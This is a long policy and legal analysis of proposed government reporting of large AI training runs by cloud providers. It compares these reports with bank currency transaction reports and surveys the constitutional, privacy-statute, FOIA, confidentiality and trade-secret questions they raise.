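The most important difference between CTRs and reports on training runs is how many there would be. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that developers will release 17 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2026. Financial institutions file more than a million times as many CTRs in a year. One official could read 17 reports in a day, so the low opening rate for CTRs is weak evidence about whether officials would use reports on training runs. The cost per report also matters much less. Even if each report took a provider a full week, the total cost would be trivial next to what banks spend on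 CTRs.

This advantage depends on a high threshold and a narrow trigger. If providers had to report every customer whose total use passed 10^25 FLOP in a year, officials would receive many reports on ordinary companies, store them, and search them when a name came up, much as they do with cash reports.

Cash is easier to measure than compute. A bank knows whether a customer deposited $9,900 or $10,100, but a cloud provider that has only billing records may be unable to tell 5 × 10^25 FLOP from 10^26. If banks made errors of this size and mistook every amount for half its true value, they would miss 65 percent of the transactions they now report, according to GAO's figures. Cloud providers would probably make fewer such mistakes, at least about training runs, because few runs are likely to fall so close to the threshold.

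The length of a training run partly makes up for this. A cash deposit takes minutes, and the money may be elsewhere by the time the bank files its report. A training run lasts weeks or months, so officials can sometimes contact the developer before it ends. The provider can also correct an early estimate while the customer is still using the chips.

A fixed compute threshold would become outdated much faster than the cash threshold did. Inflation took 51 years to reduce the real value of $10,000 by a factor of 7.3. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the cost of reaching a given number of operations falls by the same factor in about six years. Lawmakers would therefore do better to include a review schedule for the threshold in the original law. The Treasury has been able to change the cash threshold since 1972, but that power alone has not kept it up to date.

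Inflation predictably lowers the real value of the cash threshold, so an annual adjustment could correct for it. A price index could not do the same for a compute threshold, because cheaper chips are a reason to raise it while better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

Splitting a training run is harder than splitting cash, which is worth the same in ten deposits as in one. But splitting is harder to detect when a developer uses several providers. A law against splitting runs could borrow the purpose requirement from structuring law, so that changing providers to avoid a report would be an offense but changing them to get a better price would not. Prosecutors should be able to prove that the customer knew about the threshold more easily than in cash cases, since a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a run will usually have lawyers.

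The border order is a poor model for compute because it depends on geography. Cash changes hands in a physical place, and officials can name the ZIP codes they are worried about. A cloud customer can often move a job to another region with little effort, so a lower compute threshold in one state would mostly lead customers to rent elsewhere.

Banks' experience with exemptions applies more directly. Banks often find it easier to keep filing reports that nobody needs than to apply for an exemption. Cloud providers might do the same if lawmakers let them apply for exemptions for the few customers, such as OpenAI, that would otherwise trigger constant reports. A cloud rule could avoid this by automatically replacing repeated reports on a known customer with one annual update.

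## Does US constitutional law treat reports and provider-held records differently?

Yes, but the difference matters more to the provider than to the customer. Since 1974 the Supreme Court has let the government require companies to keep records on their customers and report unusually large transactions. Judges have been much less willing to let officials collect records on every customer, or inspect a company's files without giving it a chance to object. A business that rents computing has little constitutional protection in any of these situations, unless officials want the code or data it stores on the provider's machines. A 1986 privacy statute protects the business better, and could block a threshold report that the Constitution allows.

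### What the Supreme Court upheld in 1974

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". A court first asks whether officials conducted a search. If they did so to find evidence of a crime, they generally needed a warrant, which requires showing a judge probable cause. A cloud provider can invoke the amendment for its own business records, but a customer must first show a protected interest in what the provider holds, so a court may rule differently on their claims.

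In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind CTRs. The challengers, who included banks, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that a bank that copied checks on the Treasury's orders was acting as a government agent and seizing its customers' records. The Court held that merely keeping the records violated nobody's Fourth Amendment rights. It reasoned that the bank was itself a party to the transactions, that many banks had kept such records voluntarily, and that officials could read them only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena (a formal demand for documents or testimony).

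CTRs go to the government without a subpoena, so the Court needed another justification for them. It relied on *United States v. Morton Salt*, a 1950 decision that lets an agency demand information from a company if the agency has the authority to ask, the demand isn't too vague, and the information is reasonably relevant. The Court upheld the CTR requirement because it covered "abnormally large" cash transactions and mostly involved facts that the bank already had or would have wanted anyway. The Court also accepted some details that the bank would collect only because the government required them, since the list was short and related to Congress's reasons for the law.

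A threshold report on training compute has many of the same features. The provider earns money from the rental, knows the customer's name and chip-hours, and would report only exceptionally large users. The provider would have a better argument against the question in the January 2024 draft about a customer's security breaches over the past four years, because it would not normally know about them.

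The Court never decided whether CTRs violate depositors' rights. None of the depositors who sued had claimed to make a cash transaction above $10,000, so none had standing, the personal stake needed to sue. They could challenge the record-keeping rules because those affected every depositor. By the same logic, the drug company with 64 chips could sue over a rule that put its file in a government database, but not over threshold reports, which would never include it.

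The Court also upheld a requirement to report money crossing the border, partly because Congress has broad power over foreign commerce. The government could use this argument to defend a rule like the January 2024 draft, which covered only foreign customers. The comparison is imperfect because a company in Dubai that rents chips in Virginia carries nothing across a border.

Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, agreed with the result but warned that a "significant extension" of the reports would raise difficult constitutional questions. He noted that financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs, and that officials could read the reports without asking a judge. Without these two justices, the majority would have had only four votes. A concurrence doesn't bind later courts, but anyone who challenges a much lower threshold is likely to cite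 this one.

For compute, much depends on whom a lower threshold would add. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would add mostly AI companies, but a rule covering anyone who rents a server would also add political groups, journalists and people with personal websites, whose privacy is much closer to what worried Powell.

### Customers and the third-party doctrine

Two years later, in *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer has no Fourth Amendment interest in the bank's records of the account. Prosecutors had used subpoenas to get the checks and deposit slips of Mitch Miller, whom they accused of running an illegal whiskey still. Powell, writing for seven justices, reasoned that Miller had voluntarily given this information to his banks and took the risk that they would pass it on. The Court reached this result even though the Bank Secrecy Act had required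 the banks to keep the information. The rule became known as the third-party doctrine, under which people generally have no Fourth Amendment protection for information they gave to a business.

Records of a cloud customer's name, owners and payment card closely resemble the bank records in Miller. If the third-party doctrine applies to them, the customer cannot object under the Fourth Amendment when the provider reports them or hands them over in response to a subpoena.

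The Supreme Court has since limited the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held by five votes to four that police conducted a search when they got seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company. The majority reasoned that the records revealed far more than a few bank checks, and that the suspect had not really chosen to share them because nobody can live a normal life without a phone. Justice Samuel Alito objected that the Court was letting a defendant contest the search of someone else's property. But the majority called its decision narrow. It left *Miller* in place and did not consider the collection of information for foreign affairs or national security, the purposes officials would most likely give for collecting data on foreign AI developers.

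The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. On June 29, 2026, it held by six votes to three that police conducted a search when they obtained Okello Chatrie's location data, even though the data covered only two hours and came from Google. Police were investigating the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union and had a "geofence" warrant, which directed Google to find every phone within 150 meters at around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine, then the names of three, including Chatrie. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

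Lawyers disagree about how much of the third-party doctrine survives. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) says the ruling sharply limits the doctrine. TeachPrivacy, another law blog, calls this a "slow death" for the doctrine and points out that bank accounts and landline phones were also indispensable when the Court denied protection to their records. But the majority distinguished *Miller* rather than overruling it.

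According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six justices in the majority. The sixth, Justice Neil Gorsuch, would abandon the doctrine and ask whether the data was the user's property. He relied partly on Google's terms, which called the location data the user's information and let users edit, export or delete it. Under his approach, a cloud customer's rights could depend on its contract with the provider.

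*Chatrie* helps cloud customers most with the code, training data and model weights they store. The Supreme Court compared location history to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when they are on Google's servers. A developer surely regards its model weights the same way.

Usage logs are harder to classify. The provider creates them for billing, much as banks keep account records. Customers can usually also check their usage on a dashboard to control their spending, so they could argue that the log is partly theirs. Yet a record of chip-hours doesn't show anyone's visits to a doctor or a political meeting. In 1974 the Court also repeated the statement from *Morton Salt* that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals. A court would therefore probably apply *Miller* to an AI company's usage log, although the question seems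 untested since *Chatrie*.

The customer file in the January 2024 draft raises a different problem because it lists the internet address and time of each access. If someone manages a small server from home, those entries can suggest where they were. Appeals courts mostly applied the third-party doctrine to internet addresses after *Carpenter*, but those rulings came before *Chatrie*. Some courts have given little protection even to Google searches. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

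The geofence search also resembles one that officials would want to make of compute records. The police had no suspect, so they started with a place and asked Google who was there. Officials looking for an unknown developer would similarly start with an amount of computing and ask providers who used it. The Court rejected the argument that a search is harmless if officials take only a small selection from a database that covers everyone. Computing use is less private than a person's movements, but a customer could still cite this reasoning to challenge a broad query.

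Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in a concurrence that the police in *Chatrie* wanted further data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It has since moved location histories onto users' devices and says it can no longer answer such warrants. A cloud provider legally required to keep customer records could resist a broad demand, but could not avoid such demands by getting rid of the records.

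Foreign customers have a weaker Fourth Amendment claim. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Court held that the Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. The case doesn't settle whether it protects a foreign company's data on a server in Virginia. The American provider keeps its own rights regardless of who the customer is.

### The provider's right to object

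Los Angeles used to require hotels to record their guests' names, addresses, vehicles and payment methods, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the records. The Court held that hotels must have an opportunity to have a neutral decision maker review a demand before they face a penalty for refusing it.

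This protection is modest, because an agency can issue a subpoena without showing probable cause, and the company can comply or ask a judge to cancel it. The Court has allowed inspections with fewer safeguards in only four industries with a long history of close regulation: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Cloud computing probably isn't a fifth, though the government might argue that export controls on advanced chips have made it one.

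To satisfy *Patel*, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have had to let cluster operators contest the attorney general's requests for customer records before facing a penalty.

A 2018 New York City ordinance required Airbnb and similar companies to send the city monthly reports on their hosts, including names, addresses, nights rented and fees. In January 2019 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, blocked it. He found that the companies had their own Fourth Amendment interest in these records because competitors would value them and they affected the companies' relations with hosts. He thought the ordinance was probably unreasonable because the city wanted data on practically every host, every month, without suspecting any of them. The parties settled in 2020, after the city agreed to narrow the law, so no appeals court ruled on it.

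The Airbnb case is probably the closest precedent for a bulk transfer of cloud records, although a single trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. It doesn't necessarily conflict with *California Bankers*. The judges in both cases asked whether the demand on the company was reasonable, and abnormally large cash transactions are a much smaller category than every short-term rental in New York.

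### Recent rulings against financial reports

FinCEN has recently given courts several chances to reconsider such demands. Its 2025 border order, which set a $200 threshold, was the kind of extension Powell had warned about.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, in San Antonio, found in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that the border order likely violated the Fourth Amendment. This was a prediction, not a final ruling, because a preliminary injunction blocks a rule while a lawsuit continues. Under the border order, the businesses would have had to file tens of thousands of reports, up from relatively few. The judge compared the order to "using a blunderbuss to target a fly" and said that officials could use existing CTRs and ordinary investigation to get a warrant. He also doubted that cartels launder millions of dollars $200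 at a time.

The U.S. District Court (2025) in San Diego also blocked the order, in a case that included a Fourth Amendment claim. On July 13, 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld that injunction by two votes to one in *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026). McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026) explains that the judges thought FinCEN had probably issued a rule without the legally required public notice and comment. They declined to rule on the Fourth Amendment claim. Papers, Please! (2026), a civil liberties site, complained that the courts had considered only the businesses' rights, not those of the customers whose transactions FinCEN would see.

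A Texas appeal could lead to a broader ruling. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025) reported that the Fifth Circuit seemed inclined at the November 2025 argument to keep the order blocked, and that one judge called the choice of ZIP codes "random". The court was still considering the case on September 3, 2026, according to the Institute for Justice's *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026). The institute, which represents some of the businesses, also says FinCEN's latest order leaves out California and Arizona, both in the Ninth Circuit.

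A court has also struck down a FinCEN rule requiring reports on homes that companies and trusts buy without a mortgage. Best Law Firms' *Texas Court Axes FinCEN's Anti-Money Laundering Rule* says that the judge vacated the rule nationwide and doubted that FinCEN could justify it on a second attempt. FinCEN then suspended the reporting requirement. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *A court finally tells FinCEN there is nothing questionable about buying in cash* argues that requiring such reports also violates the Constitution, but the court seems to have based its decision on FinCEN's powers under the statute.

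The Corporate Transparency Act has fared better in court. It requires companies to tell FinCEN who owns them, and FinCEN keeps the information in a database. In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the act and rejected a Fourth Amendment challenge. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear two other challenges in October 2026. That did not decide whether the challenges were right. By then the Treasury had exempted American companies, so the database is much smaller than Congress intended.

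Most of FinCEN's defeats therefore concerned procedure and statutory power more than the Constitution. The Department of Commerce invited public comment on both of its 2024 proposals, so it would have avoided the mistake the Ninth Circuit identified. Congress also exempted export-control rules from the usual notice-and-comment requirement, which gives Commerce an advantage over FinCEN when it acts under that law.

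### What the privacy statutes add

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. That describes most cloud providers, but perhaps not an operator that leases an entire data center to one AI company under a negotiated contract. The act generally forbids covered providers to give customer records to the government voluntarily. What officials need in order to compel disclosure depends on the type of information:

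| Information | What officials generally need |
|---|---|
| Name, address, session times, length and types of service, network addresses, means of payment | A subpoena |
| Other customer records, probably including detailed usage logs | A court order, based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation |
| Stored code, training data and model weights | A warrant, in practice |

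A provider can disclose customer records to the government without legal process if the customer consents, if it must do so to protect its own rights or property, or if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. The act does not stop a provider from giving the same records to a private company. Stored content has stricter protection.

The act has no general exception for reports that a federal regulation requires. If Commerce ordered providers to report large training runs, a provider could argue that complying would violate the act, which a regulation cannot repeal. No court seems to have decided whether the act bars such reports on compute. Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence that permits the disclosure to a law requiring the reports. Otherwise, providers could write consent into their contracts. New York's Airbnb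 ordinance took this approach by requiring companies to get their hosts' consent, though a cloud customer might argue that it did not freely consent to a term that every provider imposed.

Congress responded to *Miller* in 1978 with the Right to Financial Privacy Act. Federal agencies that want a customer's bank records must generally use a subpoena, a warrant, a formal written request or the customer's authorization. In most cases the customer receives notice and can challenge the demand in court. But the act doesn't let banks withhold information that other federal laws require them to report, so CTRs still go to FinCEN without notice to the customer.

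Even if Congress extended the act to cloud customers, it would do little for them because it protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people. It would cover a student with a web server but not a company like OpenAI.

### Self-incrimination and compelled speech

The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination protects people but not companies. The Supreme Court established this in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) and applied it to banks in *California Bankers* (1974). An employee who keeps a company's records can't withhold them, even if they would incriminate the employee personally. Customers also have a weak claim when the provider files the report, because the government isn't forcing the customer to do anything. In *California Bankers*, the Court rejected that claim for bank records but declined to decide it for currency transaction reports (CTRs) until a depositor raised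 it about a particular report.

A person who runs a small, unincorporated hosting business could still claim the privilege against self-incrimination. The government would answer with the required-records doctrine, which comes from *Shapiro v. United States* (1948). In that case, a fruit wholesaler had to hand over sales records that wartime price controls required him to keep, even though they helped to convict him. In *Marchetti* and *Grosso* (1968), the Court refused to extend the doctrine to gamblers who had to register and report their bets for tax purposes, because gambling was a crime almost everywhere and prosecutors could readily get the information.

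Under *Grosso*, the required-records doctrine applies when the government's purpose is mainly regulatory, the records are of a kind the person would normally keep, and they have some public character. Billing records kept under an ordinary cloud regulation would probably qualify. If Congress banned training runs above 10^27 FLOP and also ordered anyone who had carried one out to report it, the order would look much more like the gambling cases. However, only an individual could claim the privilege against self-incrimination, and few individuals can afford such a run.

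A provider might also argue that a reporting requirement violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply this lenient test to a California law that made some pregnancy centers advertise state services, including abortion.

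Courts can also block requirements to report to the government. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required large social media companies to tell the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought this requirement forced companies to express views on contested subjects.

A customer's name and an estimate of its chip-hours are about as factual as a disclosure can be. The provider would have a better case against the requirement if officials asked it to judge whether the customer's model was dangerous. Confidentiality also helps the government's case. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a duty to report investments partly because only the regulator would see the information at issue.

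Customers have a separate First Amendment interest in joining or supporting groups privately. The ACLU raised it in *California Bankers*, but the Court found the claim premature because nobody had asked for the ACLU's records. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down California's requirement that charities send the state the names of their major donors. The state had collected names from tens of thousands of charities and almost never used them to open an investigation. A database of everyone who rents a server would include advocacy groups and anonymous publishers, who could make a similar argument, whereas an AI company could hardly make it about a training run.

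### Three demands on a cloud provider

Suppose the government demands three things from the hypothetical provider with 200,000 customers: a report on an AI developer that has crossed 10^26 FLOP, a copy of every customer file, and the past year's usage log for one named company.

| Possible objection | Report of one crossing | Copy of all customer files | One customer's usage log |
|---|---|---|---|
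| Provider: Fourth Amendment | Weak, fairly settled since 1974 | Strong, but mostly from trial courts | A right to review before any penalty, settled by *Patel* |
| Customer: Fourth Amendment | Weak for a company, though the Court has never ruled on CTRs | Weak for names and payments, uncertain for access times and internet addresses | Weak for a company, untested since *Chatrie* |
| Provider or customer: Stored Communications Act | Serious without consent or a new law, untested for compute | Serious, for the same reasons | Strong unless officials have the right legal process |
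| Provider: Fifth Amendment | None for a company, settled | None for a company, settled | None for a company, settled |
| Provider: First Amendment | Weak if the report is factual, mostly settled | Weak, mostly settled | Weak, mostly settled |
| Customer: First Amendment | Weak for an AI developer | Plausible for advocacy groups and anonymous publishers, unsettled | Depends on who the customer is |

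A report of a single threshold crossing is the easiest to defend constitutionally, provided that the agency has legal authority to require it. Under *Morton Salt*, courts check that authority first, and the executive order behind Commerce's 2024 training reports is no longer in force. Congress would do best to set the threshold and the report's contents by statute, and to expressly allow providers to file the report despite the Stored Communications Act. A provider would then have little left to challenge unless officials drastically lowered the threshold or added pages of questions it couldn't answer.

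The demand for a copy of all customer files is the most likely to fail. The government would cite *Miller* and the ruling that upheld the Corporate Transparency Act. The provider would answer that the Act's ownership database holds a few facts that companies report about themselves, while these files contain every customer's payment details and login times. It could add that officials need only a handful of the files and can request those separately. The provider's argument seems stronger, but higher courts have not settled the question. If the government wanted only the names and owners of the forty largest customers, the provider's case would be much weaker, because the demand would again concern unusually large users.

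The Constitution probably lets the government get the usage log with only a subpoena that the provider can contest, but the Stored Communications Act is stricter. Under the act, an export official with a valid administrative subpoena could get the company's name, payment method and session times, but would probably need a court order tied to an ongoing criminal investigation to get a detailed log of chips and jobs. An official who only wants to know whether the company is training a large model has no such investigation, and so may be unable to get the provider's log unless the customer consents or Congress changes the act.

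## Who could read the reports, and what would competitors learn?

Officials in several American agencies and some members of Congress could read a report on a training run. Competitors and journalists usually could not, unless someone leaked or stole it. A report's legal protection depends on the statute that required it, and the reports from cloud companies proposed in January 2024 would have had some of the weakest protection. Secrecy matters because competitors could use a few numbers about a run to estimate the model's size, cost and approximate release date.

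### What one report gives away

Suppose a rival obtains a report on the developer from the earlier example. The report gives the number of chips (60,000 H100s), the start date (March 1), the data center, and the planned total compute (3 × 10^26 FLOP).

To estimate the model's size from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, the rival only has to guess how many tokens the developer uses per parameter. The figures for Llama 3.1 imply about 39. With that ratio:

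parameters = √(compute ÷ (6 × 39)) = √(3 × 10^26 ÷ 234) ≈ 1.1 trillion

A ratio of 20 would give 1.6 trillion parameters, and a ratio of 100 would give 0.7 trillion. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula gives the number in use.

Assuming 40 percent utilization, the rival can then estimate that pre-training will end around July 24. If the developer released its last few models eight to twelve weeks after pre-training, the new one should appear between mid-September and mid-October. The run's 209 million chip-hours would cost $376 million at $1.80 per chip-hour, or just over $1 billion at $5.

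From the training site named in a report, competitors could learn which cloud company the developer uses and how much of that company's capacity is busy until July. A thief could also learn which building holds the unfinished model.

If a report includes the finish date, the rival can also work out how efficiently the developer uses its chips. Dividing the total compute by what the chips could have done at full speed gives a utilization of 40 percent, a measure of the engineers' skill. The January 2024 draft called for the total and both dates but not the number of chips. A rival could still assume utilization of 30 to 50 percent and calculate that the developer had between 48,000 and 80,000 H100s.

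Heim and colleagues call this kind of usage data "non-confidential" because a provider can see it without access to the customer's code or data. The label is reasonable for what the provider may look at, but the information would still be valuable to a competitor.

Removing the developer's name would help little, because so few companies train at this scale that the site or start date would usually identify it. Reporting compute as a range would help more. If the developer reported only "between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP", a rival could still estimate the model's size at about 0.65 to 2.1 trillion parameters, but its estimate of the training time on 60,000 chips would range from 48 to 482 days.

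Most of this information loses value once the model is on sale, because outsiders can then test it and estimate its compute. A leak therefore does the most damage in the months before release, so plans filed early are especially sensitive.

### Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act

A competitor might be able to get the reports through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records and requires the agency to release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone else.

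For 45 years, courts generally treated information that a company had to submit to the government as confidential only if releasing it would make such information harder for the government to obtain or would cause the company substantial competitive harm. To apply the second test, courts had to work out what a rival could infer, roughly as above. In the Eighth Circuit case *Argus Leader Media v. Food Marketing Institute* (2018), a South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much each grocery store had received in food stamps. The judges decided that the government had to release the yearly totals because they were too general to reveal a store's profit margins, inventory or marketing strategy.

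The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2019. It held that "confidential" has its ordinary meaning of private or secret, and that the competitive-harm test had no basis in the statute. A developer would therefore no longer have to prove that a rival could use its compute figures. It would mainly have to show that similar companies keep such figures private, which most do.

The Court left open whether the government must also have given some assurance of secrecy. The Department of Justice's guidance, *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, advises agencies to consider both points and says that an assurance can be implied, for example by a long practice of protecting similar records. If an agency announces in advance that it will publish the information, the exemption no longer applies. CM Trade Law's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* reports that several courts have since held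 that companies need no assurance. A compute rule could avoid the question by promising confidentiality in its text.

Agencies have long notified the company that submitted a record before releasing it, so that the company can object. If a cloud provider submitted the report, the agency would notify the provider, although the secrets belong to its customer, the developer. Unless the rule required the agency to notify the developer too, the developer might find out only if the provider told it.

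Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold a record but does not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act limits that discretion by making it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets and similar business information without legal authority. But a later statute or a valid regulation could provide that authority.

### Which statute would cover a compute report?

Some statutes protect reports more strongly. The Export Control Reform Act's confidentiality clause, in the U.S. Code section *Enforcement*, covers license applications and anything companies submit under record-keeping or reporting requirements. Officials must keep this information from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that releasing it is in the national interest. The act also exempts most such decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, which would make them hard for a company to challenge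 in court.

The Defense Production Act gives the company more say over confidentiality. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, information is protected if the president deems it confidential or the person who supplies it asks for confidential treatment. The president can lift the protection in the interest of national defense. Otherwise, anyone who willfully discloses the information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The section is temporary, so a permanent reporting system would need a secrecy rule that did not depend on Congress renewing it.

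The Bank Secrecy Act exempts currency transaction reports from federal and state public-records laws, but lets the Treasury share them widely within government. The Act covers financial reports, so Congress would have to copy or extend its terms to protect reports on compute.

| Law behind the report | How does it protect the report from the public? | Which compute measures would it cover? |
|---|---|---|
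| Export Control Reform Act | Officials must withhold it unless release is in the national interest | License applications under the November 2026 rule; probably any reports under the Remote Access Security Act |
| Defense Production Act | Officials must withhold it if the filer asks or the president deems it confidential | The notices from developers and cluster owners proposed in September 2024 |
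| Emergency economic powers | Apparently no special clause, so Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act apply | The cloud companies' reports proposed in January 2024 |
| Bank Secrecy Act | Exempt from public-records laws | None, unless Congress extended it |

The January 2024 draft would have collected the most detailed facts about a customer's run, but under the law that protects them least specifically. Commerce could have promised in the final rule to keep those facts secret, which would probably have been enough for Exemption 4 to apply. A confidentiality clause in a statute would be safer, because an agency can rewrite its own regulations.

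### Congress, other agencies and allied governments

Under all of these rules, a report can go beyond the office that receives it. Federal officials who hold information relevant to enforcing export controls must share it with the other agencies that enforce those controls, unless that would expose intelligence or law enforcement methods. Commerce can also share licensing and enforcement information with other agencies case by case.

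The chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can request any report filed under the export regulations, and Commerce must provide it. The committee may not disclose confidential information unless the full committee decides that keeping it secret is contrary to the national interest. The Government Accountability Office can also see the information, under similar limits. This access lets Congress and the GAO check whether Commerce is using the reports, but a few dozen more people could read them.

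Allied governments would have good reason to want the reports, because only officials who can combine several countries' totals would notice a training run split across those countries. But the sharing provisions of the Export Control Reform Act concern American agencies and don't expressly provide for giving a company's report to a foreign regulator.

Congress faced a similar problem with the reports that companies handling certain chemicals must file under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* exempts some of that information from public requests but lets officials give it to the treaty's Technical Secretariat, an international body. The government must normally give notice before disclosing protected information in the national interest. A compute law could similarly name the foreign regulators that may receive a report, and limit what they get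 to the developer's name, the training run's dates and its total compute.

### Rules in Europe, California and New York

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. They can exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. American export law is less clear about sharing such information with foreign regulators.

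Some of what companies report to the European Commission could become public. The Commission must publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so rivals may learn that a model is on it, but not how many chips trained it. Members of the public can also request Commission documents. The Commission can withhold them to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

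California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from the state's public-records law. State officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. Developers may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls such provisions a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of lawsuits, although they can also make the published documents less informative. New York's RAISE Act also exempts trade secrets.

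Neither state collects routine reports on the size of training runs, so these exemptions mostly protect safety information. If a state required such reports, it would need to extend its public-records exemption to them.

### Trade secrets as property

If the government takes a company's trade secret, the company may be able to demand payment. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without just compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property for this purpose.

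Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. It sued because the law let the agency publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court's ruling depended on what the law said when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Before October 1972, the pesticide statute did not address confidentiality and the Trade Secrets Act did not guarantee it, so the company could not count on secrecy. From October 1972 to September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets and the government promised to protect it, so disclosing that data might be a taking. After that, the statute openly allowed disclosure, and Monsanto accepted those terms by applying.

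Even for the protected years, the Court would not stop the agency from using the data. Monsanto's remedy was to claim compensation afterwards.

Lawmakers should therefore decide at the outset which parts of the compute reports they will eventually publish. If a statute provides for the release of each run's total compute after two years, a developer that files under it will have little basis for claiming compensation. If the statute guarantees permanent secrecy and Congress later removes that guarantee, the government may have to pay for publishing the reports it already holds. The comparison with pesticides isn't exact, because Monsanto received a valuable registration in return for its data, while a developer whose cloud provider reports its training run gets nothing and may have had no say.

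Elon Musk's company xAI is testing these principles in a lawsuit challenging California's AB 2013. Since January 1, 2026, that law has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as its sources, its size and whether it includes personal information. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to its methods, as quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

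On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had described the industry in general and never claimed that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". To win, a company has to identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from what everyone in the field knows, even though it wants to say as little as possible about them.

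xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the court had not published a decision by November 28. The duty to publish remains in force, and the trial court has paused its proceedings. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling would not settle whether the law takes xAI's property.

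Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that xAI's claim will succeed. He argues that specific instructions are easier to defend as trade secrets than general facts, because rivals can copy the instructions directly. A developer can reveal that it filters its data without revealing how. He also suggests that disclosure to regulators might serve some of the public's interest with less harm to the company.

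On that reasoning, a developer would have a weak property claim against a confidential compute report, because the total is a general fact about the run and would stay secret as long as officials kept it confidential. The developer would have a better claim if the report contained its exact schedule and utilization and the government then published them without having warned that it might. The California law also covers models released since 2022, before the law existed, which Sokhansanj thinks could help xAI. A reporting rule that applied only to future runs would avoid that problem.

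### When regulators lose data

Laws against disclosure do not stop every employee or hacker. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and a network of investigative journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports. The reports described over $2 trillion in transactions, mostly from 1999 to 2017, and named banks' customers, many of whom had not been charged with a crime. Natalie Mayflower Edwards, a senior adviser at the Treasury's FinCEN, had given reports to a BuzzFeed reporter and was sentenced to six months in prison in 2021. The stories exposed serious failures at large banks, but the leak also showed that one insider with ordinary access could release thousands of legally confidential reports.

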